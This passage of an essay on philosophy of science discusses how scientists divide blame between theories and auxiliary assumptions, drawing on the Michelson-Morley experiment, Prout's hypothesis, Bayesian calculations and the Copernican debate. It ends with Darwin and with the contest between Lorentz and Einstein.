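This repair is convincing because the heat model didn't use the discrepancy it was meant to explain, so it could easily have given too small a push. However, *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) combined two heat models, put the thermal share of the anomaly at only 12.1 ± 5.7%, and concluded that it remained a mystery. The 2012 result still seems better supported, since two separate methods led to it.

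### Michelson and Morley's experiment

Physicists once thought that a medium called the ether carried light, as air carries sound. *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (Michelson and Morley, 1887) aimed to test one hypothesis from Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, that the ether stays at rest while the Earth moves through it. The popular story makes a broader claim, that the experiment proved the ether doesn't exist and Einstein resolved the resulting crisis with special relativity.

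If Fresnel was right, light on Earth should behave like a swimmer in a river, who takes longer to go upstream and back than to go the same distance across and back. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light in two, sent the halves out and back at right angles to each other, and brought them together again. Two such beams produce bright and dark bands, called fringes, which shift if one beam falls behind the other. Let *D* be the length of each path, *V* the speed of light and *v* the speed of the Earth. The distances that the light travels through the ether are then approximately

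$$\text{along the motion: } 2D\left(1+\frac{v^2}{V^2}\right) \qquad \text{across it: } 2D\left(1+\frac{v^2}{2V^2}\right)$$

The difference is *Dv*²/*V*². When the whole apparatus turns through 90°, the paths swap roles and the difference reverses, so the fringes should shift by twice that amount. The Earth moves round the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which makes *v*²/*V*² about 10⁻⁸. Mirrors reflected the light back and forth until each path was about 11 metres long, or 2 × 10⁷ wavelengths of yellow light. The expected shift was therefore

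$$2 \times (2 \times 10^7) \times 10^{-8} = 0.4 \text{ of a fringe}$$

The optical parts stood on a stone slab 1.5 metres square, which floated on mercury so that it could turn without bending. It turned once every six minutes while an observer took a reading at each of sixteen marks. The shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected amount and probably less than a fortieth. Since the shift depends on the square of the speed, Michelson and Morley inferred that the Earth was moving through the nearby ether at less than a quarter of its orbital speed, and probably less than a sixth.

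Michelson's first attempt, in 1881, shows how an error in the auxiliary assumptions can weaken such a result. He overlooked the effect of the Earth's motion on the beam travelling at right angles to it. The physicist Alfred Potier pointed out the mistake, and Hendrik Lorentz analysed it. The correct prediction was a shift of 0.04 of a fringe, half of what Michelson had calculated. According to *The Michelson-Morley Experiment*, which compares the later repeats, he could rule out only shifts larger than 0.02. He and Morley therefore built a more sensitive version.

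In 1887 Michelson and Morley considered their result sufficient to refute Fresnel's explanation, but they also discussed two other theories of the ether. George Stokes had assumed that the Earth carries the nearby ether along with it, which fits the result, but Lorentz had shown that Stokes's theory contained two incompatible conditions. Lorentz's own compromise between Fresnel and Stokes would also fail, they wrote, if the ether is at rest relative to the Earth's surface. They allowed that the solar system's motion might by chance have cancelled most of the Earth's orbital motion that July, so they planned to repeat the measurement every three months. They also suggested trying it on a mountain top, where the Earth might drag the ether along less.

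Physicists tried several of these responses. Lorentz kept a stationary ether and supposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through it. Einstein's theory later had to compete with his. In the 1920s Dayton Miller thought he had detected the ether's motion on Mount Wilson in California. *The Michelson-Morley Experiment* gives his shift as 0.08 of a fringe, about 7% of the expected amount, whereas a 1927 experiment limited any shift to less than 1%. Michelson believed in the ether until he died in 1931.

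Einstein's route to relativity doesn't fit the popular story either, because Michelson's experiment seems to have mattered little to his reasoning. His 1905 paper mentions failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion relative to the "light medium", but it doesn't name Michelson, and it begins with a different puzzle about magnets and electric currents. Einstein later said he wasn't sure whether he had known of the experiment at the time, though he probably had.

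### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's in London, concluded that a judge should assess a research programme rather than a single theory. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims, surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters change something in the belt and leave the core alone. For Newton's followers, the core was the laws of motion and gravitation, and the list of planets belonged to the belt.

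Since supporters will always make repairs, Lakatos judged the repairs by what they predict. A repair is theoretically progressive if the new version of the theory predicts something that the old one didn't. It is empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of those predictions. A programme degenerates when its repairs only accommodate facts that are already known. Proposing Neptune was progressive in both senses, but proposing Vulcan was only theoretically progressive, because astronomers looked for the predicted planet and never found it.

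Lakatos invented a story about how long someone can defend a theory against failed predictions. An astronomer finds a planet off the course that Newton's theory predicts, and he proposes that an unseen neighbour is pulling on it. When nobody can find the neighbour, he says it is too small for existing telescopes and asks for a bigger one. When the bigger telescope finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he says a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. None of these steps is unreasonable, because each is testable and could have led to a discovery as impressive as that of Neptune, but he never admits that anything counts against Newton's theory.

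Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test can be applied only in hindsight. A programme that is degenerating today may recover tomorrow, so Lakatos can't say when to abandon it, and a standard without a time limit rules nothing out. Lakatos largely accepted that a degenerating programme may recover, and Mayo notes that he conceded supporters could defend any hard core progressively. He replied that his test is a way of keeping score, not a guide to what scientists should do next. Someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as she admits that it is degenerating. Lakatos conceded a lot here, but the score can still help people who have to divide money or journal space between programmes.

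Two further replies seem stronger. The first is that half of the test can be applied immediately, because a judge can ask what new observation a repair predicts on the day someone proposes it. "There is a planet here" passes, while "something unknown disturbed the orbit" fails because it predicts nothing new to look for. The second is that scientists can work on a theory without believing it. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on Bayesian answers to Duhem, gives the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who kept developing his theories although he knew they had done badly in tests. It also argues that scientists need some theory to work with, and that before Einstein they had no alternative to Newton's of similar scope. If scientists can choose what to work on without waiting for a verdict, it is less troubling that verdicts come in hindsight, and there is room to keep more than one programme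 going.

### Prout's hypothesis

The history of chlorine shows how long the wait can be. In 1815 William Prout, an English doctor, published calculations suggesting that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. His papers, reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, give a less tidy account than popular versions, in which he simply noticed that most measured weights were whole numbers.

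Prout took air to be a chemical compound of exactly four parts nitrogen to one part oxygen by volume, and calculated the densities of the two gases from that. He thought hydrogen too difficult to weigh accurately, so he calculated its density from that of ammonia, which contains nitrogen and hydrogen. These calculations made oxygen exactly 16 times as dense as hydrogen, and nitrogen exactly 14 times. For chlorine, he started from the measured density of hydrogen chloride and raised it by about 0.5%, because he thought the experimenters had probably made the same proportional error as they had with oxygen and nitrogen. This made chlorine exactly 36 times as dense as hydrogen. A direct measurement by Thomas Thomson, which Prout cites, would have made it about 35.8 times as dense.

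Air is a mixture, so Prout had relied on a false assumption to correct the chlorine figure. Measurements at the time were also rough. Prout's own experiment put potassium at exactly 40, while a figure from the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, converted to the same scale, comes to about 39.3. With errors this large, a heavy element's weight could have differed from the predicted whole number by most of a unit without anyone being able to tell.

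With better methods, chemists found that chlorine's atomic weight was close to 35.5. Prout's supporters first blamed impure samples, but further purification did not bring the figure up to 36. Others proposed that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, or some smaller fraction, which accommodated 35.5. Then better measurements gave 35.46. By the middle of the century the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who had given the hypothesis a fair trial, considered it an illusion. The historian John Theodore Merz (1906) wrote that it was hardly possible to maintain it any longer. *Edward Williams Morley and the Atomic Weight of Oxygen* credits the final refutation to Morley, who had also looked for the ether with Michelson. His measurements in the 1890s put oxygen's atomic weight at about 15.88 times that of hydrogen, clearly short of 16.

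The programme was degenerating by Lakatos's test, because the impurity repair made a new prediction that failed, and the fractions were chosen to fit a figure chemists already had. Yet the supporters had been partly right. In the early twentieth century physicists discovered isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight but hardly at all in their chemistry. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* gives chlorine's modern atomic weight as 35.45. Chemists had measured an average, since about three quarters of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37. The samples really were mixtures, but of two kinds of chlorine that no chemical purification could have separated.

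Prout's hypothesis is still false as he stated it, because atoms also contain neutrons and their weights aren't exact multiples of hydrogen's. But it was closer to the truth than the view that atomic weights follow no pattern. A judge who called the programme degenerating in 1890 would have read the evidence correctly but missed that Prout was partly right. If a developer had rewarded an AI system for progressive repairs, the reward for proposing Neptune would have come within weeks, while any reward for Prout's idea would have taken about a century.

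### Dividing the blame with Bayes' rule

Bayesians hope to do better than hindsight by calculating how much a failed prediction should lower the probability of each claim behind it. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used Prout's hypothesis as an example in their 1989 book on scientific reasoning, and *The Duhem Problem* reports their figures. They suppose that a chemist of Prout's time was 90% sure of the hypothesis and 60% sure that the measurements and chemicals were good enough to reveal the true weights. She then learns that chlorine's measured weight is 35.83.

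If the two claims are independent, there are four possibilities, and their prior probabilities follow by multiplication. The chemist also needs to know how probable the measurement was in each case, but only the ratios matter. The ratios in the third column reproduce Howson and Urbach's results:

| Possibility | Prior | Relative likelihood of 35.83 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
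| Hypothesis true, measurements good | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothesis true, measurements poor | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.878 |
| Hypothesis false, measurements good | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.073 |
| Hypothesis false, measurements poor | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.049 |

The first likelihood is zero because good measurements of a whole number can't give 35.83. The second is higher than the last two because a poor measurement of 36 will probably land fairly near 36, whereas if the hypothesis is false, the weight could have any decimal part. Each posterior is the product in its row divided by the total, 0.82. The probability of the hypothesis therefore falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while the probability that the measurements are good falls from 0.6 to 0.073. Given these beliefs, Prout and Thomson were right to blame the measurements.

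Suppose the chemist had been only 70% sure of the hypothesis. The last three products become 0.56, 0.18 and 0.12, which total 0.86. The probability of the hypothesis then falls from 70% to 65%, and the probability that the measurements are good falls from 60% to 21%. The failed prediction still counts mainly against the measurements, though less decisively. A sceptic who started at 30% for the hypothesis would end at about 26% for it and 45% for good measurements, so she would have little reason to correct other people's figures.

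Jon Dorling had introduced this method with an example from astronomy. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have shown that Newton's theory explains why the Moon is gradually speeding up, but John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the prediction no longer matched the observation. Astronomers blamed the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation are too small to matter. Dorling also used priors of 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the assumption, but he took the observation to be 50 times as likely if the assumption was false as if the assumption was true and Newton's theory false. The theory's probability then falls only from 0.9 to 0.898, while the assumption's falls from 0.6 to 0.003. If the prediction had succeeded, as people first believed, the theory's probability would have risen to 0.996. This would explain why astronomers celebrated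 Laplace's result and treated Adams's correction as a minor embarrassment.

It is tempting to conclude that the less probable claim always takes the blame. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that this is wrong. Writing odds as the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, he obtains

$$\text{new odds on } T = \frac{\text{old odds on } T}{1 + r \times \text{old odds on } A}$$

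Here *r* is the share of the rival theories' total probability that belongs to those that could explain the observation without giving up *A*. In the Moon example *r* is 1/50, and the odds on Newton's theory fall from 9 to 9/1.03, or about 8.7. If we reverse the priors, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the assumption falls to 0.067, but the theory still falls only to 0.56 because no rival does better.

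The chlorine example would change in the same way if a rival theory had led chemists to expect about 35.8, making the third likelihood in the table 20 instead of 1. The probability of the hypothesis would then fall from 0.9 to 0.37, while the probability that the measurements were good would stay at 0.61. Dorling thinks such rivals are normal in the social sciences. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall, but they rose. Plenty of other theories had implied the rise, so his supporters couldn't reasonably put all the blame on an auxiliary assumption.

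### What the calculation leaves to judgement

Mayo doesn't think that any of this solves Duhem's problem. If scientists swap the numbers for *T* and *A*, the same arithmetic leads them to blame the theory instead, so a Bayesian can reconstruct either verdict afterwards. To decide which claim is at fault, scientists must still decide which probabilities are right. Dorling's reversed example answers part of this objection, since swapping the priors alone doesn't change the verdict. To reverse it, they must also swap the likelihoods, which means claiming that some rival theory explains the observation. They can check that claim against existing theories, though they still have to decide how plausible each one is.

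The figures for Prout are open to more specific objections. *The Duhem Problem* argues that a prior of 0.9 was too high, because chemists on the Continent were always sceptical. It also questions whether the two claims were independent. Chemists had come to believe in whole numbers because of measurements made with much the same techniques that they now blamed for the chlorine result. If those techniques were too poor to count against the hypothesis, they were also too poor to have made anyone 90% sure of it. This second objection is more serious, because a different prior wouldn't remove it. The calculation would still discredit the methods almost entirely without reducing confidence in the evidence they had produced for the hypothesis.

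A deeper limitation is that scientists can only guess how much probability to reserve for theories that nobody has thought of. On Dorling's Moon figures, an astronomer in 1859 who was 90% sure of Newton's theory and 60% sure that no unseen matter lay near the Sun should have become 99.7% sure that the matter was there after learning of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. She would have been wrong despite correct arithmetic, and the theory that explains the 43 arcseconds didn't yet exist for her to consider. Mayo points out that Dorling leaves a probability of just 0.1 for all the alternatives to Newton, known and unknown, and that some Bayesians recommend leaving much more.

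She proposes asking which tests each claim has survived. A failed prediction counts against the theory only if the auxiliary assumption has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed an error in it. It counts against the assumption only if there is separate evidence that the assumption is false. Often neither condition holds, and the right conclusion is that nobody yet knows where the error is. In her view this describes the Moon example better than a probability of 0.003 does, since the failure by itself gave no positive evidence of tidal friction. Her approach also fits the Pioneer case, where the temperature records gave positive evidence for the push from heat.

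A Bayesian can make use of the same kind of test. Suppose the astronomer of 1859 looks for the unseen matter, and each search has a 90% chance of finding it if it exists. Every failure divides the weight of the possibilities that include the matter by ten:

| Failed searches | Probability of Newton's theory | Probability that there is no unseen matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
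| 2 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The discrepancy alone hardly lowered the probability of Newton's theory, but after three failed searches the theory is probably false, even though nobody has proposed a replacement. This result assumes that the searches are independent. If a dust cloud could hide the planet from every telescope, the second and third searches would add much less evidence, and the astronomer would have to rule out the cloud before giving the later searches full weight.

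## Choosing between rival theories before a decisive test exists

An astronomer who gives up on Newton's theory after three failed searches has no other theory to turn to. In 1588, by contrast, astronomers had three arrangements of the heavens to choose from, and no observation could yet show which was right.

In Ptolemy's model, from the second century AD, the Earth stands still. Each planet moves round a small circle called an epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger circle enclosing the Earth. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year, and that the other planets circle the Sun too. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a compromise in 1588, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a stationary Earth.

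All three theories had to explain why planets sometimes seem to go backwards. Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves westwards for some weeks and then turns east again. Ptolemy says this happens when Mars is on the inner part of its epicycle. According to Copernicus, Mars only appears to turn back because the faster Earth is overtaking it, much as a slower car seems to slide backwards when you pass it.

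### Accuracy

The historian Owen Gingerich (1975) found in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* that Copernicus's predictions were about as bad as Ptolemy's. He calculated where the planets really were and compared this with published predictions from Ptolemaic and Copernican tables. Both sometimes misplaced Mars by about 5°, ten times the width of the full Moon. Dwarkesh Patel's essay repeats a common view that Copernicus's predictions were worse.

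Tycho's notebooks contain a more detailed record. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, an essay in an online review, collects 301 comparisons that he made between 1564 and 1601 of observed longitudes (positions along the zodiac) with the predictions of both theories:

| | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
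| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 |

Copernicus did much better for the three outer planets, though for their latitudes Ptolemy was closer in 84 of 132 comparisons. A count of wins also leaves out the margins. In 1600 Ptolemy was closer for Saturn every time, but never by more than 5 arcminutes (a twelfth of a degree). In late 1591 Copernicus had usually been closer by almost 3°. The notebooks do support Gingerich's account of the worst errors. In August 1593 the Ptolemaic tables put Mars more than 5° too far ahead, and the Copernican tables put it more than 4° too far behind.

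Inference concludes that astronomers had a purely observational reason to adopt Copernicus's theory, but the figures support only the narrower claim that the Copernican tables were better for most planets. Those tables date from 1551 and the Ptolemaic ones from the thirteenth century, so newer measurements may explain some of the advantage. Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* points out that the two systems are so similar geometrically that putting the Sun at the centre doesn't by itself improve the predictions.

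Nobody had these comparisons in 1543, and they gave Tycho, who made them, no reason to accept that the Earth moves, which he never did. According to course notes from Tufts University, the Sun, Moon and planets always have the same relative positions in his system as in Copernicus's, apart from small differences in their orbits. If a developer had rewarded an AI system for predicting where the planets appear, the system would have received the same reward for using either theory.

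### The number of circles

Popular histories often claim that Copernicus needed only 34 circles, compared with Ptolemy's 80. The 34 is Copernicus's own total from an early sketch of his theory. *From the epicycles of the Greeks to Kepler's ellipse* quotes his count: seven circles for Mercury, five for Venus, three for the Earth, four for the Moon, and five each for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn.

Gingerich calls the contrast with 80 circles a myth. When he recalculated the thirteenth-century tables, he found that they used Ptolemy's plain theory, with a single epicycle for each outer planet, rather than the epicycles on epicycles that medieval astronomers supposedly kept adding. The leading predictions of the early sixteenth century matched those tables too closely to have come from a more elaborate theory. Gingerich counts 15 circles for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus, including only those that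 determine longitude.

Even this result depends on what one counts. Copernicus's total rises to 22 if it includes the slow turning of the planets' orbits, and *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* points out that Ptolemy's epicycles can also be counted in more than one way. According to notes from the University of Texas, the two theories have about the same number of epicycles, but Copernicus's are much smaller in size.

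Copernicus needed extra circles because he rejected one of Ptolemy's best devices. Ptolemy had let the centre of an epicycle move at a varying speed that looks steady only from an off-centre point, later called the equant. Copernicus thought that heavenly motion had to be uniform. Tycho agreed and praised him for avoiding the equant, but *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* (Blair, 1990) explains that Copernicus's combination of circles produces almost the same uneven motion. For Mars, the two methods agree to within about 4 arcminutes of longitude. Planets speed up and slow down because their orbits are ellipses, so the equant was a good approximation. Physics Today's *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* describes its removal as a large step backward.

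### What each theory explained without adjustment

Gingerich still thinks that Copernicus made a profound simplification, because his theory fixes the relative sizes of the orbits. In Ptolemy's theory, an astronomer could double both of Venus's circles without changing where it appears in the sky. Copernicus didn't have this freedom, because he explained every planet's apparent motion partly by the motion of the same Earth. For example, Venus never appears more than about 46° from the Sun. When it reaches that limit, our line of sight just touches its orbit, so the lines from Venus to the Earth and to the Sun form a right angle. Treating the orbits as circles gives

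$$\frac{\text{radius of Venus's orbit}}{\text{radius of the Earth's orbit}} = \sin 46^\circ \approx 0.72$$

The planets' backward motions are also less arbitrary in Copernicus's theory. In 79 years Mars travels round the zodiac about 42 times and goes backwards 37 times, and 42 + 37 = 79. In 71 years Jupiter makes 6 circuits and goes backwards 65 times, which again add up to the number of years. Copernicus's theory explains this because the Earth goes round the Sun 79 times while Mars goes round 42 times, so the Earth must overtake Mars 37 times. Ptolemy could have given each epicycle any speed, and had to choose the one that fitted the observations. Tycho complained in a letter of 1588 that nothing in Ptolemy's theory explained why the planets' epicycles kept step with the Sun.

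In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact can count as a novel prediction even if everybody already knew it, as long as the scientist didn't use it to build the theory. Worrall developed this idea, and Crupi (2023), in *The case of early Copernicanism*, gives a version that doesn't depend on what the scientist was thinking. A theory gains strong support when it lets us work out one observed fact from another that would otherwise tell us nothing about it. With *T* for the theory and *E* and *F* for the two facts, the main condition is

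$$(T \text{ and } E) \Rightarrow F, \quad \text{but } T \text{ alone does not imply } F$$

The two facts must also be logically independent. Here *E* is the number of circuits Mars makes in 79 years and *F* is the number of times it goes backwards.

Crupi uses this condition to argue against the view, held by many scholars, that the early Copernicans were merely lucky. Duhem held that Cardinal Bellarmine, who opposed treating the Earth's motion as established, had logic on his side and that Galileo and Kepler did not. Kuhn thought the harmonies in Copernicus's theory could appeal only to a limited and perhaps irrational group of astronomers. Lakatos and Zahar replied in 1975 that known facts had supported Copernicus from the start, but Thomason objected in 1992 that they had ignored Tycho.

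This objection is serious, because Tycho's system also forces Mars to go backwards 37 times in 79 years. Crupi answers that Tycho's system is only a minor variant of Ptolemy's, since the planets can follow identical paths round the Earth in both. But one could just as easily call it a minor variant of Copernicus's, since the relative positions match there too. Crupi seems right that astronomers had good reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy before 1600, but the same reason favoured Tycho, so it didn't show that the Earth moves.

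### The phases of Venus

In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's. The University of Oxford's *The phases of Venus, 1610-23* explains why this ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement, which always places Venus roughly between the Earth and the Sun. Its bright side would then face mostly away from us, and we would never see more than a narrow crescent. Galileo saw a full Venus, which must have been on the far side of the Sun. Museo Galileo notes that he took this as confirming Copernicus, although Tycho's system, in which Venus also circles the Sun, accounts for the same phases.

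Suppose an astronomer had given Ptolemy's theory a probability of 50%, Tycho's 30% and Copernicus's 20%. The phases of Venus rule out Ptolemy's theory and are equally likely under the other two, so Tycho's rises to 60% and Copernicus's to 40%. Copernicus's theory has doubled in probability, but so has Tycho's, which still leads by three to two. *The Tychonic System* (Vanin, 2026) describes an older arrangement that could also have kept the Earth at the centre, with only Mercury and Venus circling the Sun.

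The phases follow from Copernicus's theory if we assume that Venus shines only by reflected sunlight, but it is doubtful that Copernicus predicted them himself. *Copernicus on the Phases and the Light of the Planets* (1965) quotes an earlier writer who could trace the story that he did only to John Keill's eighteenth-century lectures. That writer found no mention of it in Kepler, Galileo or the early biographies of Copernicus. By Zahar's standard, it doesn't matter whether Copernicus foresaw the phases, because he didn't use them to build his theory.

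### The missing parallax

If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. You can see the same effect by looking at a raised finger with each eye in turn. Astronomers call the shift parallax, and it is smaller for more distant stars.

Without a telescope, the best observers could measure positions to about one arcminute, which is 1/3,438 of a radian. Let *R* be the distance from the Earth to the Sun and *d* the distance to a star. In six months the Earth moves to the other side of its orbit, a distance of 2*R*. If the star shifts by less than an arcminute in that time, then

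$$\frac{2R}{d} < \frac{1}{3438}, \quad \text{so} \quad d > 6876\,R$$

Saturn, the most distant planet then known, is less than 10*R* from the Sun. A Copernican therefore had to believe that the stars were about 700 times as far away as Saturn, whereas Tycho could place them just beyond it.

There is little evidence for the common claim that Aristarchus's contemporaries rejected his theory because nobody could see this shift. His own account of the Earth's motion is lost. Archimedes describes it in a few lines, including its claim that the sphere of the stars is immense compared with the Earth's orbit. A letter to Physics Today (2008) cites Plutarch, who wrote more than three centuries after Aristarchus. Neither ancient writer mentions anyone rejecting the theory over parallax, although Aristotle had already used a similar argument against a moving Earth.

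Ancient astronomers couldn't measure star positions accurately enough to test well for parallax. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (2017) puts the typical error at about 25 arcminutes in Ptolemy's star catalogue and about 20 in Ulugh Beg's fifteenth-century catalogue. Tycho's measurements were far more accurate, but he still found no parallax.

He combined this with an argument about the size of stars. They look like small discs, and Tycho estimated that the brightest were more than two arcminutes across. A star that looks one arcminute wide from a distance of 6,876*R* must be 2*R* wide, which is as wide as the Earth's orbit and more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. The Copernican astronomer Christoph Rothmann replied by asking what was absurd about a star of that size.

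Early telescopes made the stars' discs look smaller but didn't settle the argument. Galileo measured Sirius at about 5 arcseconds (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute), but the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured it at 18. Riccioli also thought a telescope would reveal a parallax as small as 10 arcseconds. If none appeared, the stars would have to be even further away, and the largest would again be almost as wide as the Earth's orbit. Sanderson's *Galileo backed Copernicus despite data* reports the physicist Christopher Graney's conclusion that Galileo's observations should have led him to Tycho's system.

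Vanin disagrees. He calculates that a star as large as the Sun that looks 3 arcseconds wide would be 600*R* away. To be 6,876*R* away, it would have to be about 11 times as wide as the Sun, which is large but hardly absurd. Graney is still right that the size argument was a respectable scientific objection, at least on Riccioli's figures. Riccioli's reasoning was sound, but it relied on the false auxiliary assumption that the discs showed the stars' real widths. The discs are optical effects produced by the eye and the telescope, and the stars themselves are far too small to show any width in such instruments.

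Tycho had also tried to test the theories with Mars. He looked for a parallax caused by the observer's position on the Earth, rather than the Earth's position in its orbit, and believed in 1584 that finding none had disproved the Earth's annual motion. But Mars comes equally close to the Earth in Tycho's own system, so, as Vanin points out, the result should have counted against that system too. The underlying problem was that Tycho, like other astronomers of his time, took the Sun's distance to be about a twentieth of its true value. He therefore expected a shift of several arcminutes, when the real one is less than half an arcminute.

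### From Newton to Bessel

Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses in 1609. In 1687 Newton showed that ellipses follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Michael Nielsen told Dwarkesh Patel that he finds Newton's theory compelling because the same ideas explain the planets' orbits, the paths of thrown objects and the tides.

Newton could also check that gravity reaches the Moon. It is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so gravity there should be 60², or 3,600, times weaker than at the surface. The strength needed to hold the Moon in its orbit can be calculated separately from the radius *r* of the orbit and the time *T* that it takes. In modern figures, the two results are

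$$\frac{9.81}{3600} \approx 0.0027 \text{ m/s}^2 \qquad \frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2} = \frac{4\pi^2 \times 3.84 \times 10^8}{(2.36 \times 10^6)^2} \approx 0.0027 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Newton's theory finally gave astronomers a strong reason to choose Copernicus over Tycho. Two bodies that attract each other both circle their common centre of mass, which is closer to the heavier one. The Sun is about 330,000 times as massive as the Earth, so the Earth does nearly all the moving. Newton's own estimate of this ratio was lower but led to the same conclusion.

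Crupi quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that Tycho's system was clearly the best available theory until then. Vanin thinks it was an ad hoc compromise from the start. Tycho's own figures gave the Sun 139 times the Earth's volume, so he had to explain why such a large body circled a small one. He could do this only by supposing that the heavens were made of a lighter kind of matter, although his own observations of a new star and a comet had undermined Aristotle's account of the heavens. Salmon's claim therefore seems too strong, but an astronomer who preferred Tycho's system in 1650 wasn't ignoring the evidence.

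The first direct evidence of the Earth's motion round the Sun came from a failed search for parallax. Robert Hooke claimed in the 1670s to have found the parallax of a star in the constellation Draco, but he was wrong. In the 1720s James Bradley observed the same star and found that it shifted by about 20 arcseconds each way during the year, but at the wrong times for parallax. He realised that the Earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to arrive, just as vertical rain seems to slant towards someone who runs through it. The Earth moves at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, which should produce a shift of about a ten-thousandth of a radian, or 20.6 arcseconds, close to what Bradley observed.

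In 1838 Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni. The full shift is about 0.6 arcseconds, a hundredth of what Tycho could have detected, and puts the star roughly 660,000*R* away. Patel calls the wait from Aristarchus to Bessel a 2,000-year verification loop, but this treats parallax as the only test of whether the Earth moves. Bradley had supplied good evidence that it does more than a century before Bessel, and Newton's theory was a strong argument for it before that.

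### Darwin's cumulative case

When Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, Thomas Huxley thought himself extremely stupid for not having had the idea. Patel suggests that the theory appeared so much later than Newton's, despite being simpler, because it allows no decisive test like the Moon calculation. The evidence for it was cumulative. Fossils showed intermediate forms, naturalists had recorded on voyages how species are distributed, and pigeon breeders had shown how much selection can change an animal. Charles Lyell's geology implied that the Earth was old enough for natural selection to have worked.

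Several pieces of modest evidence can together make a very strong case. Suppose a naturalist starts with odds of 1 to 100 on common descent, the claim that different species share ancestors. She then finds ten independent kinds of evidence, each three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Together they multiply her odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, to about 590 to 1. If the ten kinds overlap so much that they amount to two, her odds rise only to 9 to 100. The difficult part is deciding how much they overlap.

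She would also have to be clear about what the evidence supported. Darwin's book argued for common descent and for natural selection as the main cause of change, but the fossils and the distribution of species supported the first claim much better than the second. Most biologists accepted common descent within about twenty years, but many doubted until the 1930s that natural selection was the main cause.

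Darwin did make risky predictions, so Patel goes too far in saying that the theory can't be decisively tested. In 1862 he inferred from an orchid in Madagascar, whose nectar lies almost 30 centimetres deep, that a moth must exist with a tongue long enough to reach it. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903. A checkable calculation, on the other hand, can mislead. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that its crust was probably about 100 million years old, which seemed too short for natural selection. His arithmetic was correct, but he wrongly assumed that heat moves through the interior only by conduction. The Moon calculation was a better guide than Kelvin's because its assumptions were correct.

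### Lorentz and Einstein

Lorentz's response to Michelson and Morley's result led to a theory that no experiment could easily tell apart from Einstein's. By 1904 he had equations that convert the measurements of someone at rest in the ether into those of someone moving through it at speed *v*. In modern form, with *c* for the speed of light, they are

$$x' = \gamma\,(x - vt), \qquad t' = \gamma\left(t - \frac{vx}{c^2}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

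They imply that moving rulers are shorter and moving clocks run slower by the factor *γ*. At the Earth's orbital speed, *γ* exceeds 1 by only about five parts in a billion.

Einstein used the same equations in 1905 but understood them differently. Lorentz believed that objects really shrink as they move through the ether. According to Nielsen, Lorentz introduced *t*′, which he called local time, without giving it much physical meaning. Henri Poincaré came closer to treating it as the time that moving clocks show, but in 1909 he still thought that some force squeezes moving objects. Einstein derived the equations from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity and that all these observers measure the same speed of light. In his view, nobody is absolutely at rest, and when two observers pass each other, each measures the other's rulers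 as shorter than their own.

Physicists couldn't choose between Lorentz's and Einstein's theories by measurement, and some early experiments seemed to count against both. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that agreed better with a rival theory by Max Abraham, though later work reversed this result. Einstein's theory was more attractive partly because it didn't need Lorentz's assumptions about how the ether affects matter, or a special state of rest that Lorentz's own equations made undetectable. Einstein's principles also applied to every kind of force, so they restricted what future theories could look like, and they helped lead him to general relativity. Zahar argued that Einstein's programme moved clearly ahead on the evidence only in 1915, when general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit.

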